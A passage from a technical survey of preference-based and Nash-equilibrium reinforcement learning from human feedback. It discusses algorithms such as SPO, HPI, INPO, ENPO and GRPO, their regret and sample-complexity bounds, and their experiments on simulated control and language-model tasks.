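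Another way to remove the bias is to solve the penalised game, make its solution the new reference, and repeat. If $p^*$ is a minimax winner of the original game and $\pi'$ solves the penalised game with reference $\mu$, the formula for the penalised solution implies

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, \pi') \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, \mu) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \mu).$$

Each repetition therefore brings the policy closer to the winner, unless the policy has stopped changing. On the three-option matrix with $\alpha = 0.1$, the divergence from the winner falls from $0.070$ to $0.012$ after one solution and to $0.002$ after two.

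*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) also reports that the last iterate converges to a solution of the original game. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists optimistic updates and methods that repeatedly call another algorithm among the approaches to that game. It also notes that most work in this area still covers only single-step feedback.

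## Unknown dynamics and sampled comparisons

The theorems for SPO, HPI, MTPO and OMPO all assume exact payoffs, and computing these requires knowing the transitions and the oracle's true margins. A robot in an unfamiliar building has neither, and can only run an episode, show a rater the result alongside another, and record which one the rater prefers.

### States that the robot seldom reaches

Suppose a corridor has ten junctions with four exits each, and every wrong exit leads to a dead end. The rater prefers a robot that gets through the corridor to one that doesn't, and has no preference between two robots that fail. If the robot picks exits uniformly at random, it reaches the tenth junction in an average of one in $4^9 = 262{,}144$ episodes and gets through the corridor in about one in a million.

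This is not a problem with exact payoffs, because the algorithm computes the Q-values at the tenth junction in the first round. With sampled episodes, the learner at that junction receives no payoff until the robot arrives there. Until then, the learners at earlier junctions can't learn either, because all failed episodes tie. The local-regret reduction weights each learner's regret by how often the comparator visits its junction. The comparator may pass the tenth junction in every episode, in which case the untrained learner's regret gets full weight.

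A robot that deliberately tries untested exits can map the whole corridor in at most 40 episodes. Sampling from the current policy is therefore not enough in general, and the algorithm has to explore.

### Learning from single comparisons

The rater's noise is easier to deal with. Each answer is only $+1$ or $-1$, so estimating a margin near zero to within $0.1$ takes about 400 answers. But a no-regret learner does not need an accurate estimate in each round. If the estimates are right on average, their errors largely cancel over many rounds.

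Swamy and colleagues use this fact in a version of SPO for sampled comparisons. A single Hedge learner chooses among $n$ whole policies. In each round it draws two policies $i$ and $j$ independently from its current distribution $p_t$ and obtains a comparison $m$ between them, positive if $i$ did better. The estimated payoff of policy $k$ is

$$\hat u_t(k) = m\left[\lambda\,\frac{\mathbb{1}[k=i]}{p_t(i)} \;-\; (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\mathbb{1}[k=j]}{p_t(j)}\right],$$

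where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is any fixed number between 0 and 1. Dividing by the probability of the draw, a technique called importance weighting, makes up for the rounds in which the learner does not draw $k$. Both terms have the same average, the true payoff of $k$ against $p_t$, because the margin is antisymmetric. Their theorem takes $m$ to be the margin between the two policies, but one rater's verdict on one trajectory from each has the same average.

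In the first round on the three-option matrix, each option has probability one third. Suppose the learner draws $a$ and $b$, the rater prefers $a$, and $\lambda = \tfrac12$. The estimates are $+1.5$ for $a$, $-1.5$ for $b$ and $0$ for $c$. The true payoffs are $-0.2$, $+0.2$ and $0$, so the estimates for $a$ and $b$ have the wrong sign and are far too large in magnitude, although the average over many draws is correct.

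To limit the size of the estimates, the learner follows Hedge most of the time but draws uniformly with a small probability $\gamma$. The divisor must then be the probability after this mixing, or the estimates become biased. Swamy and colleagues proved that the average policy has a gap of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. The proof needs a bound on the average square of the estimates, although they say it requires only that the estimates be unbiased. In the short proof for Hedge, the term $\eta^2$ in each round becomes $\eta^2 \sum_k p_t(k)\,\hat u_t(k)^2$. The average of that sum can be as large as $n$ for $\lambda = 1$ or $n/2$ for $\lambda = \tfrac12$, so using both halves of the comparison halves the variance term.

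The regret then grows as $\sqrt{T n \log n}$ instead of $\sqrt{T \log n}$. A task with ten states and two actions has 1,024 deterministic Markov policies. Reaching a gap of $0.1$ over these policies takes about 2,800 rounds with exact payoffs and roughly 1.4 million with single comparisons, even before accounting for uniform mixing.

The theorem covers a finite set of policies, not a learner at each history. To estimate payoffs, a learner at one history would have to divide by the probability of reaching that history times the probability of the action. At the end of the corridor, that product starts at about one in a million, so the estimate would be zero in nearly every round and very large in the rest. The robot also could not calculate the product without knowing the transitions.

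### Asking for comparisons in batches

Human raters cannot give feedback after every policy update, so Swamy and colleagues suggest freezing the policy while it generates $B$ pairs of trajectories, then sending all the pairs to the raters at once. They state that the learner is still no-regret if $B$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the total number of pairs.

With exact payoffs, batching only reduces the number of updates from $T$ to $T/B$. The bound on the gap therefore rises from $2\sqrt{\log n/T}$ to $2\sqrt{B\log n/T}$, which still goes to zero as $T$ grows if $B$ grows more slowly than $T$. For three options, 10,000 rounds and batches of 100, the bound rises from $0.021$ to $0.21$.

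Batching increases regret much less when the comparisons are noisy, because averaging $B$ estimates also divides their variance by $B$. The same proof then gives regret of order $\sqrt{T(B+n)\log n}$. With 1,024 policies, batches of 100 increase this bound by about 5%.

### Two separate copies of the task

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, handle unknown transitions by turning the problem into a game that existing algorithms can solve. Two players act in separate copies of the decision process, and each player's choices can depend only on the history of their own copy. At the end, the oracle compares the two trajectories, and its answer is the only payoff. Each player's strategy in a solution of this game is a minimax winner of the original problem.

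The limit on what each player sees is essential. In the two-junction task, a player who saw the rival turn right at the first junction could expect RR and answer with LL. This strategy depends on seeing the rival's moves, so a robot that acts alone could not follow it.

When the oracle judges only the final states, each player faces a decision process with fixed, unknown transitions and a reward that changes every episode. One example is a cleaning robot judged by how the kitchen looks when it has finished. This problem is called an adversarial Markov decision process. Unlike in the version Even-Dar and colleagues studied, the learner does not know the transitions and sees rewards only along its own trajectory.

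Wang and colleagues run one solver for such problems in each copy. After each episode the oracle compares the final states, and the solver whose state wins receives a reward of 1 for its last action, while the other receives 0. All earlier rewards are zero. If the regret of each solver over $K$ episodes is at most $\beta K^{1-c}$ with high probability, then

$$K = \left(\frac{4\beta}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/c}$$

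episodes produce an average policy with a gap of at most $\varepsilon$. They measure the gap with win probabilities and add both players' sides, which gives the same number as the optimality gap on the $[-1,1]$ scale.

The factor of 4 follows from the earlier argument about two learners. Their average policies have a joint gap of at most the sum of their average regrets, $2\beta K^{-c}$. Keeping only one of the policies and playing it against itself can at most double this gap.

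For tasks with $S$ states and $n$ actions, they use a solver that Chi Jin and four colleagues published in 2019. It keeps a set of transition probabilities that are consistent with the data, and its importance weights divide by the largest probability of a visit that this set allows. This makes the estimated losses at rarely visited states too small, which encourages the learner to go there. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{S^2 n H^3 K}$ up to logarithmic factors, so a gap of $\varepsilon$ takes about

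$$\frac{S^2 n H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes and the same number of queries. With ten states, four actions, ten steps and a gap of $0.1$, that is 40 million, or 640 million if we include the factor of $4^2$. SPO's tightest bound for exact payoffs was about 27,700 rounds, but each of those rounds required a calculation over every history. Here a round consists of one episode per copy and one question.

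They also cover tasks with infinitely many states whose transitions and rewards are linear in $d$ known features. Their solver has regret of order $dH^2K^{6/7}$ over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, so reaching a gap of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $d^7H^{14}/\varepsilon^7$ episodes. Halving the gap takes 128 times as many episodes. With ten features, ten steps and a gap of $0.1$, the formula gives $10^{28}$ episodes. The result shows that the growth is polynomial, but the number is too large to help in planning how many episodes to run.

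### Preferences over whole trajectories

An oracle that judges whole trajectories does not provide the reward for each state and action that a solver for changing rewards needs. For this case, Wang and colleagues adapt optimistic maximum likelihood estimation. The algorithm starts with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of candidate transition functions and a set $\mathcal{M}$ of candidate preference functions, and assumes that each set contains the true one. It discards candidates that fit the data much worse than the best candidate does, then plans as if the most favourable remaining candidates were true. This leads it to parts of the task where the remaining candidates still differ.

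When running the current policy is enough to collect informative data, the number of episodes is of order

$$\frac{d_{\mathcal{P}}\log|\mathcal{P}| + d_{\mathcal{M}}\log|\mathcal{M}|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $d_{\mathcal{M}}$ is the eluder dimension of the preference functions, roughly the number of mistakes a learner can make before the data determine the right function, and $d_{\mathcal{P}}$ plays a similar role for the transitions.

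The bound is useful only if the preferences have a known structure. If the oracle's answer on each pair of trajectories can be anything, the learner can be wrong about every pair separately. The ten-step task with ten states and four actions has more than $10^{31}$ pairs, and $d_{\mathcal{M}}$ is at least that large. If the preferences depend on a few known features, $d_{\mathcal{M}}$ can be small. The bound also counts only episodes, not computation, and the planning step may have to search through every combination of candidate model and policy.

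Preferences that come from a reward require less data. Wang and colleagues place an interface between the oracle and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The interface queries the oracle only when the reward functions that still fit the data differ on a trajectory, and otherwise supplies the reward itself. When the oracle compares single state-action pairs, about $SnH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough, a factor of $S$ fewer than for general final-state preferences.

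That interface requires the curve that maps reward differences to win probabilities, and its number of queries grows as the inverse square of the curve's smallest slope. For the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model and total trajectory rewards between 0 and 10, the slope can fall to about $0.000045$, which multiplies the query bound by nearly 500 million. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a finer analysis could avoid this.

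### When an opponent can change the transitions

The two-copy construction works because neither player can affect the other's copy. In a general Markov game, the players share one environment, and the next state depends on both their actions. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) proves that learning a best response to a fixed, unknown opponent in such a game is as hard as learning parity with noise.

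In that problem, someone secretly chooses some of the positions in a string of bits. The learner sees random strings, each labeled by whether the number of ones in the secret positions is odd, but a fixed share of the labels are wrong. The learner could find the positions with simple linear algebra if every label were correct, but nobody knows an efficient method that works despite the errors, and researchers believe that none exists.

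An opponent can pose this problem in a small game. At each of 100 steps, the opponent picks one of two states at random, so the learner sees 100 random bits. The learner then guesses 0 or 1 and wins if the guess matches the opponent's last action, which is the parity of the bits at the secret positions 90% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The best response wins 90% of episodes, but a learner that wins noticeably more than half must have learned to predict the parity.

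A learner with no regret against every opponent would have to learn this best response. Bai and colleagues conclude that running a separate no-regret algorithm for each player cannot be an efficient general way to solve Markov games. They credit earlier work with first showing that achieving no regret against arbitrary opponents is computationally hard.

When the robot and its opponent act in separate copies of the environment, the opponent cannot choose which states the robot sees, so it cannot link its own behaviour to them. The same difficulty can still arise if the oracle judges whole trajectories. Suppose the environment shows the robot random bits, and a noisy rater prefers robots whose last action matches the parity of the bits at some secret positions. If the rater compares each trajectory only once, finding the minimax winner again means learning parity with noise. A modest number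 of episodes may be enough to identify the winner, but no known algorithm could do so efficiently.

Finding an equilibrium of a Markov game is easier than finding a best response to an arbitrary opponent, if one algorithm controls both players. Nash V-learning, which Bai and colleagues introduced, needs about $H^6S(n_1+n_2)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where the two players have $n_1$ and $n_2$ actions. This matches the lower bound of $H^3S(n_1+n_2)/\varepsilon^2$ except for the power of $H$.

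The method has a no-regret learner at each state, but ordinary regret is not the right measure for it, because the visiting weights change with both players' choices. Instead the algorithm estimates the value of each state from the values of later states, in the manner of Q-learning. At the $t$-th visit, the new estimate gets a weight of

$$\frac{H+1}{H+t}$$

and the old one keeps the rest. Early estimates rest on poor values for later states, and this rule gradually forgets them. With ten steps, the last tenth of a long series of visits receives about 69% of the total weight. Each local learner must have low regret under these same weights, since low regret averaged equally over all visits would not control the error of the estimate.

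Solving the preference problem this way would be wasteful. Two copies of a ten-state task form a game with 100 joint states. With ten steps, four actions and a gap of $0.1$, the bound for this game is about 80 billion episodes, compared with 40 million above, ignoring constants and logarithms in both. The solution would also let each player react to the other's copy, which the preference problem forbids.

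### Exploration for language models

INPO and similar methods for language models collect comparisons by sampling replies from the current model. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, proved that this can fail badly when the penalty for leaving the reference model is weak. They constructed a game in which INPO almost never samples the replies that would reveal its weakness. Let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty on win probabilities. If INPO draws a fixed number $N$ of samples per round for $T$ rounds, and

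$$4N(T+1) \le \delta\, e^{1/(4\beta)},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the gap in the penalised game stays above a fixed constant in every round. For $\beta = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the condition still holds after about 1.8 billion samples.

Their remedy is Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), which trains a policy together with an explorer. Each round takes three steps:

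- ENPO draws pairs of replies, one from an earlier policy and one from the explorer, and estimates how often each reply in its data beats the current policy.
- It fits the next policy to the Hedge update for the penalised game, with an extra term that favours replies the current policy recently produced. The extra term keeps the new policy close to the old one.
- It chooses a new explorer that gives high probability to replies on which the new policy and some alternative policy disagree, if the data so far say little about that disagreement.

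The sum of the gaps over $T$ rounds then grows as $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors, and depends polynomially rather than exponentially on $1/\beta$. ENPO does not fit a preference model or call a minimax oracle, a subroutine that solves a whole game. It assumes it can search exactly over a finite set of policies, both for the next policy and for the explorer. That set must contain the solution and nearly every policy that an exact update would produce.

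The constants are very large. For $\beta = 0.01$, with the most favourable values of the other quantities in the theorem, the bound on the average gap falls below 1 only after about $4 \times 10^{16}$ rounds, and round $t$ uses on the order of $t^3$ comparisons. ENPO's advantage over INPO is therefore in how the bounds grow as $\beta$ shrinks, not in guarantees at sample sizes anyone could collect.

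A variant called BENPO has a much smaller bound. The sum of its gaps is at most of order

$$\frac{d\,\log(T|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{\beta},$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is a finite set of candidate preference functions that contains the true one and $d$ measures its complexity. In return, BENPO needs a minimax oracle and exact best responses. Nan and colleagues list earlier methods with logarithmic bounds that either depend exponentially on $1/\beta$ or require linear preference functions. They leave open whether any method can achieve a logarithmic bound without a minimax oracle.

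For experiments they replaced ENPO's searches with gradient steps and a cheap substitute for the explorer, and called the result DENPO. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds on 20,000 prompts per round. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, averaged over three training runs. The starting model scored 28.6%:

| Hedge learning rate, relative to the default | INPO | DENPO |
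|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8% | 44.3% |
| 2 | 44.2% | 45.5% |
| 4 | 39.6% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 26.8% | 47.9% |

DENPO still worked at large learning rates where INPO failed, but INPO scored slightly higher at the default rate. Their best scores differ by about two percentage points, and INPO did best at the lowest rate tested, so it might have done better at an even lower one. The two highest rates also used a weaker penalty. DENPO adds both the stabilising term and the explorer, and the table does not show their separate effects. The training comparisons came from a reward model, so the experiment did not test exploration under cyclic preferences.

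## Neural-network versions and their tests in simulated control

A robot with continuous joint angles almost never returns to exactly the same state, so a table with one learner per state or history is useless. The practical versions of SPO and HPI instead use a neural network that maps the state to a distribution over actions. They estimate payoffs from sampled behaviour and use them as rewards in a standard reinforcement learning method. None of the earlier theorems covers these versions, so the evidence for them comes from experiments, nearly all with simulated robots.

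### SPO with a queue of recent trajectories

Practical SPO keeps a queue of recent trajectories, usually 10 to 100. In each iteration, the policy runs for one episode and the oracle compares the new trajectory with every trajectory in the queue. The average margin becomes the new trajectory's reward. For example, if it beats seven of ten and loses to three, its reward is $+0.4$. The new trajectory then replaces the oldest one.

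The experiments use two methods to update the policy. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) takes several gradient steps on each batch of new data, but its objective stops rewarding changes to an action's probability beyond a set limit. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) stores past steps in a replay buffer, learns Q-values from them, and adds a bonus for acting randomly. Both methods roughly follow soft policy iteration, so Swamy and colleagues use them in place of exact Hedge updates.

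With a queue, the policy competes against recent versions of itself instead of the current one. A longer queue gives a more accurate average (the sampling error is at most about $0.32$ with 10 comparisons and $0.1$ with 100), but its opponents are older and each episode requires more oracle comparisons. SAC adds another delay, because the rewards in its replay buffer come from comparisons with earlier queues. When Swamy and colleagues used a queue of 100, they cut the buffer from a million steps to 100,000 to keep these rewards from becoming too outdated.

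### Spreading one reward over many steps

PPO and SAC work best with a reward at every step, but SPO's oracle compares only whole trajectories. Swamy and colleagues therefore split each trajectory's reward $r$ equally among its $H$ steps, giving each step $r/H$. The total doesn't change, so the same policies remain best.

Giving the whole reward at the last step would also preserve the total, but these methods discount later rewards. With the discount factor of $0.99$ in SPO's control experiments, the first action in a 1,000-step episode would receive only about $0.00004$ of a reward given at the end. Spreading the reward evenly across the steps raises that share to about a tenth. This may be why the equal split made learning much faster in practice.

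However, the split gives late actions too little credit. PPO and SAC judge an action by the rewards that follow it, since an action normally cannot affect earlier rewards. Here it can, because the last action may decide the comparison and so change the reward of every step. Without discounting, an action at step $h$ receives only

$$\frac{H-h+1}{H}$$

of the outcome. In a ten-step episode, the first action receives all of it and the last receives a tenth. With a separate learner at each history, this would only lower the learning rate at later steps, since it multiplies all the Q-values at a history by the same factor.

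The networks also take only the current state as input, not the history. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that this can make accurate values hard to learn.

### SPO against an iterated reward model

Swamy and colleagues compared SPO with a method that learns a reward model from trajectory comparisons and keeps updating it as the policy changes. Both methods used the same reinforcement learning algorithm and policy networks. Freezing the reward model partway through training made the results steadily worse, so the continually updated model was a stronger baseline than the usual reward model, which is fit only once. Every test used a formula as the oracle, and the control tests used ten random seeds.

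The first tests used the three-option preference cycles described earlier, on which SPO came close to the minimax winner. Each run lasted 50 million steps with a queue of 1,000. The reward-model method was sensitive to how often the reward model was updated. With infrequent updates, the policy settled early on an arbitrary option, but more frequent updates made training unstable.

A harder cyclic task used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot on a flat plane. The oracle compared only the robot's final positions, with a weight of 70% on direction and 30% on distance from the origin. A trajectory lost on direction to any that finished at most 45 degrees ahead of it around the origin. Greater distance was better, up to 10 units. By symmetry, a minimax winner should choose all directions equally often and finish far from the origin. Over 60 million training steps, the robot's final position moved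 around the origin in circles with a radius of about 10. Swamy and colleagues could not calculate the exact winner for this task, so they compared only the general pattern.

They then tested SPO on tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, using an oracle that always preferred the trajectory with the higher total reward. Such preferences should suit a method that learns a reward model, but SPO learned as fast as the reward-model method or faster. It also used 1 million oracle calls, compared with 2.5 million for the reward-model method, although they had not tuned either method to save calls. With a queue of 100, a million calls cover 10,000 episodes. At ten seconds per comparison, a person would need almost four months without a break to answer them all.

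When some of the oracle's answers were flipped at random, SPO did about as well as the reward-model method on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. The paper suggests that the reward model averages out errors across many comparisons, while SPO averages only over its queue. If 20% of answers are wrong, a true margin of $+1$ shrinks to $+0.6$, and averaging over 100 comparisons leaves an error of about $0.08$. The paper proposes training a preference model during learning to reduce the noise, but does not test this.

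In the final test, the oracle preferred high total reward as long as the last quarter of the episode earned no more than a limit $r_{\max}$. A policy that earns reward at a constant rate can get at most $4r_{\max}$ under this rule, so exceeding that total requires earning reward more slowly in the last quarter than before it. SPO consistently exceeded $4r_{\max}$, while the reward-model method often struggled to. But the reward model scored each state-action pair separately, so it could not represent a limit on one quarter of the episode. A model that also received the time step and the reward earned so far might have done better.

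### HPI and HPI-Clip with neural networks

SPO relabels the data and leaves the policy update to an existing method, whereas Colaço Carr and colleagues derive a gradient update directly from HPI. They choose the next policy by maximising

$$\sum_{s,a} x_t(s,a)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_t(a\mid s)}\left[Q_t(s,a) - \frac1\eta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_t(a\mid s)}\right],$$

where $\theta$ contains the network's parameters and $x_t$ is the current policy's occupancy measure. The ratio outside the brackets converts an average over the current policy's actions into an average over the new policy's actions. In each state, the objective is therefore the average Q-value under the new policy, minus $1/\eta$ times its KL divergence from the old one. The policy that maximises this is proportional to $\pi_t(a \mid s)\,e^{\eta Q_t(s,a)}$, which is exactly the Hedge update.

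With exact optimisation, this version has the same guarantee as tabular HPI. The neural version replaces the occupancy measure with sampled steps, compares each step with stored ones to estimate its payoff, and trains a second network to predict future payoffs. It then takes a limited number of gradient steps on the objective.

HPI-Clip replaces the KL penalty with PPO's clipping rule. Let $\rho$ be the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and $A$ its advantage. The objective for that action is

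$$\min\{\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\,A\},$$

where clipping replaces any ratio outside the interval with the nearer endpoint. An action with a positive advantage therefore gains nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%.

HPI-Clip reduces to PPO when the margin is a difference between two rewards. The payoff of a state-action pair is then its reward minus the current policy's average reward. Subtracting this constant from the reward at every step shifts all Q-values and state values equally, so the advantages do not change. Since HPI-Clip and PPO use the same clipped objective, they make the same update.

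This argument depends on episodes not ending early. Suppose a robot earns one point for every step it stays upright, and the episode ends when it falls. PPO learns to keep the robot upright because longer episodes earn more points. But the margin between any two upright steps is zero, so HPI-Clip gets no training signal to avoid a fall if it assigns no value to what follows the fall.

Colaço Carr and colleagues had a similar problem in practice. On easy tasks such as balancing a pendulum, performance collapsed once the stored opponents were nearly optimal and the policy could rarely beat them. They fixed this by adding 100 random steps from the first policy to the comparison set. When margins are reward differences, adding weak opponents raises every payoff by the same amount, which in principle matters only if episode length can vary.

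### Tests on thirteen tasks

Colaço Carr and colleagues tested both versions on 13 tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Eleven were standard tasks, such as making a simulated cheetah run or a humanoid stand up, and the margin was the difference in reward between two steps. Each algorithm trained for a million steps with ten seeds, in episodes of up to 2,048 steps. The score was the area under the learning curve, so both learning speed and final performance affected it.

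The other two tasks had cyclic preferences. Reacher-NT adapts the Ant preference to a two-jointed arm whose fingertip should trace a large circle. In Walker2d-NT, a two-legged robot counts as high, fast or stable at each step, depending on which feature of its posture or movement is strongest. High beats fast, fast beats stable, and stable beats high, so a minimax winner spends a third of its time on each.

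The table counts a result as better or worse than SPO only if the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap:

| Algorithm and tasks | With the true margin | With a learned preference model |
|---|---|---|
| HPI-Clip, 11 standard tasks | better on 7, worse on 1 | better on 7, worse on 1 |
| HPI, 11 standard tasks | better on 6, worse on 1 | better on 8, worse on 1 |
| HPI-Clip, 2 cyclic tasks | better on both | better on both |
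| HPI, 2 cyclic tasks | better on both | better on both |

With the true margin, SPO beat HPI-Clip on Walker2d and HPI on Humanoid. With learned models, it beat both only on Inverted Pendulum. Colaço Carr and colleagues also ran PPO with the true reward on the standard tasks. They plotted its learning curves but did not report on how many tasks it did better or worse. By the argument above, HPI-Clip should learn about as well as PPO on tasks whose episodes never end early.

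Most of the advantage over SPO probably comes from more detailed feedback. HPI receives a payoff for every step, whereas SPO gives every step the average payoff of the whole trajectory. To test this, Colaço Carr and colleagues varied the number of steps over which the algorithm averages its payoffs. Averaging over one step corresponds to HPI-Clip, and averaging over the full episode corresponds to SPO. Performance fell in most environments as this number grew. HPI-Clip is a good choice when an oracle can judge single steps, but the tests do not show that it would outperform SPO given the same feedback.

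Step-by-step comparison also requires far more answers. Comparing each of a million steps with 200 stored steps takes about 200 million margins per run. A formula can supply that many but a person cannot, so the runs with learned preference models are closer to how people might use HPI. For those runs, the researchers first trained each algorithm with the true margin and saved 500 trajectories from different stages of training. They sampled 100,000 comparisons from these trajectories, fitted three preference models to them, and retrained the algorithm with the models. The data therefore included behaviour learned with the true margin, so an algorithm that did well in the first run may have had better data for the second.

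SPO's implementation also used PPO instead of the SAC used in the 2024 tests. Colaço Carr and colleagues kept PPO's default learning rate for SPO after finding that a higher rate made default PPO worse. They tuned HPI's learning rate on three of the eleven standard tasks. They left out MTPO and OMPO, saying that both solve a penalised problem, although only MTPO does.

The results on the cyclic tasks depend on an estimate of the optimality gap. Every 200,000 steps, the researchers trained a new PPO opponent against the policy and recorded how well it did. This can underestimate the gap, since PPO may not find the strongest opponent, so they also plotted the behaviour. As the estimated gap shrank, the arm traced a wider circle and the walker divided its time more evenly among the three features. In Reacher-NT, the published pseudocode gives some pairs of positions the same angle score in both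 orders, so its margin lacks the antisymmetry that the theory requires.

### The average policy and the policy returned

SPO's theorem applies to the average policy, but its practical version returns the iterate that does best on validation data. Returning that iterate makes sense when margins are reward differences, because the best iterate is then at least as good as the average policy. With cyclic preferences, every iterate can be easier to beat than the average. The circles in the Ant test appeared only over the course of training. A single policy that always ends in the same direction would lose on direction to one that goes slightly further around the origin.

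The test on three-option cycles avoided this problem by measuring the average choice over all of training. Its success supports the theorem about the average policy but provides little evidence about the policy that the practical algorithm returns.

HPI returns the last iterate by default. Colaço Carr and colleagues did this on the eleven standard tasks, but on the two cyclic tasks they added a step called behaviour cloning, which trains a network to imitate recorded actions. They saved one trajectory from each of the roughly 490 iterations, and then trained the final network on all of them to maximise

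$$\sum_{s,a} \bar x(s,a)\,\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

If the network can represent any distribution over actions, the solution is the same policy that tabular HPI returns. States appear in the data as often as the iterates visited them, so the correct weights don't have to be calculated separately.

The networks in these tests were less flexible because they chose actions from a normal distribution, which has a single peak. Cloning can therefore change the behaviour it is meant to average. If half the iterates push a joint fully forward in some state and the other half push it fully back, the best-fitting normal distribution has its mean at no push, an action that none of the iterates chose.

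Only HPI and HPI-Clip received the cloning step, so their advantage over SPO on the cyclic tasks may come partly from averaging. Colaço Carr and colleagues also chose the cloning settings based on performance on Reacher-NT, one of the two cyclic tasks. Running SPO with the same cloning step would separate the effect of averaging from that of more frequent feedback.

Even with an exact average, there were too few updates for the theorem to give a useful bound. With 2,048 steps per update, a million steps allow about 488 updates. For the earlier example with four actions, $\tau = 10$ and margins of at most $0.5$, HPI's bound on the gap after 488 rounds is about $1.07$, but the gap can never exceed $0.5$.

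### Win rates within a group of replies

A queue does not work for language models, because comparing replies to different prompts makes little sense. Swamy and colleagues therefore give a version of SPO that samples $k$ replies to the same prompt and rewards each by its average margin against the others:

$$r(y_i) = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i} M(y_i,y_j).$$

Like INPO's single comparisons, this reward is correct on average even when $k = 2$. If the oracle ranks four replies consistently and always returns $+1$ or $-1$, their rewards are $+1$, $+\tfrac13$, $-\tfrac13$ and $-1$. The rewards in a group sum to zero because the oracle is antisymmetric. Swamy and colleagues did not test this version.

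Later work uses similar rewards with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that samples several replies to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, which removes the need for a second network to estimate values, and usually divides the result by the standard deviation. *Think-RM* (2025) stores preference strengths between replies in an antisymmetric matrix and uses the rescaled row sums as advantages, which are the same as SPO's group reward apart from the scale. *ArenaRL* (2026) defines the same kind of win rate for trajectories of language-model agents, and *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) uses the win rate over all pairs as a baseline in tests on long-form writing.

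GRPO with groups of two replies optimises a win rate, even when the judge gives numerical scores. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation turns any two different scores into $+1$ and $-1$. The average advantage of a reply is then its probability of winning minus its probability of losing. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) connects this to the game in Nash learning from human feedback.

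For larger groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes SPO's update. If four replies win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, the reply with two wins has an advantage of $+0.45$. If the judge is less consistent and they win 2, 2, 1 and 1, a reply with two wins has an advantage of $+1$. GRPO gives the same win rate more than twice the weight when the judgements conflict, whereas a Hedge update would give it the same weight in both cases.

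Comparing all pairs takes a lot of computation, as *IRPM* (2026) also points out. A group of 16 replies has 120 pairs, while a single-elimination tournament needs only 15 matches, plus any comparisons used for seeding. *ArenaRL* therefore uses the full set of comparisons mainly as a standard for judging tournaments that need fewer. *ArenaFlow* (2026) ranks trajectories in a seeded tournament and converts the ranks into rewards, then passes the credit down within each trajectory instead of dividing it equally among the steps.

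Tournament ranks can depend on the draw when preferences are cyclic. Suppose reply $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$, and one of them goes straight to the final. If it is $a$, then $b$ beats $c$ in the first match and loses to $a$ in the final. By symmetry, whichever reply skips the first match always wins. If every pair is compared instead, each reply wins once and all three get the same reward.

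*Pref-GRPO* (2025) separates two possible benefits of win rates, though in models that generate images, not text. Converting a reward model's scores into win rates made training more stable than maximising the scores directly, so part of the benefit did not require direct comparisons between images. Using a model that compares images in pairs gave the best overall results.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers the training of a large language model, describes a use of comparisons that takes less computation. The developers compared each reply with an anchor response and used the verdict as the GRPO reward. They found that this worked better than scoring each reply separately, which confined the scores in a group to about a quarter of the available range. They also had to subtract a length penalty because the judge favoured longer replies.

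Training a policy against a fixed anchor is ordinary reward maximisation, not self-play. On the three-option matrix with $b$ as the anchor, $a$ gets the highest reward because it is the only option that beats $b$, even though it always loses to $c$. Comparing replies with other replies from the current policy would lower the reward for $a$ as $c$ became more common.

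## Compared with policy iteration on a reward

With a fixed reward, every round of policy iteration gives a policy at least as good as all the earlier ones. SPO and HPI guarantee only that each exact update gives a policy that beats or ties the one just before it. When preferences are cyclic, a long run of such wins can end with a policy that loses to an early one.

### Beating the previous policy

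Suppose every local learner makes one Hedge update, which turns the policy $\pi_t$ into $\pi_{t+1}$. The performance difference lemma gives the margin between the two:

$$M(\pi_{t+1},\pi_t) = \sum_s d_{t+1}(s) \sum_a \big(\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)-\pi_t(a\mid s)\big)\,Q_t(s,a),$$

where $d_{t+1}(s)$ measures how often the new policy visits $s$. For SPO, $s$ stands for a history. The left-hand side contains only one margin because the old policy's margin against itself is zero.

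Under the Hedge rule, $\log(\pi_{t+1}/\pi_t)$ equals $\eta Q_t$ minus a constant for each state. That constant cancels in the inner sum, since the changes in probability add up to zero. The inner sum is therefore

$$\frac1\eta \sum_a (\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t)\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}}{\pi_t} = \frac1\eta\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\,\|\,\pi_t)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_{t+1})\Big],$$

which is never negative. The new policy wins unless the action probabilities stay the same in every state it visits. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, proved a version for single decisions, with only the first of the two KL terms as the guaranteed win.

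If margins are differences in reward, the margin between successive policies is the rise in average reward. These rises add up:

$$M(\pi_T,\pi_1) = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} M(\pi_{t+1},\pi_t).$$

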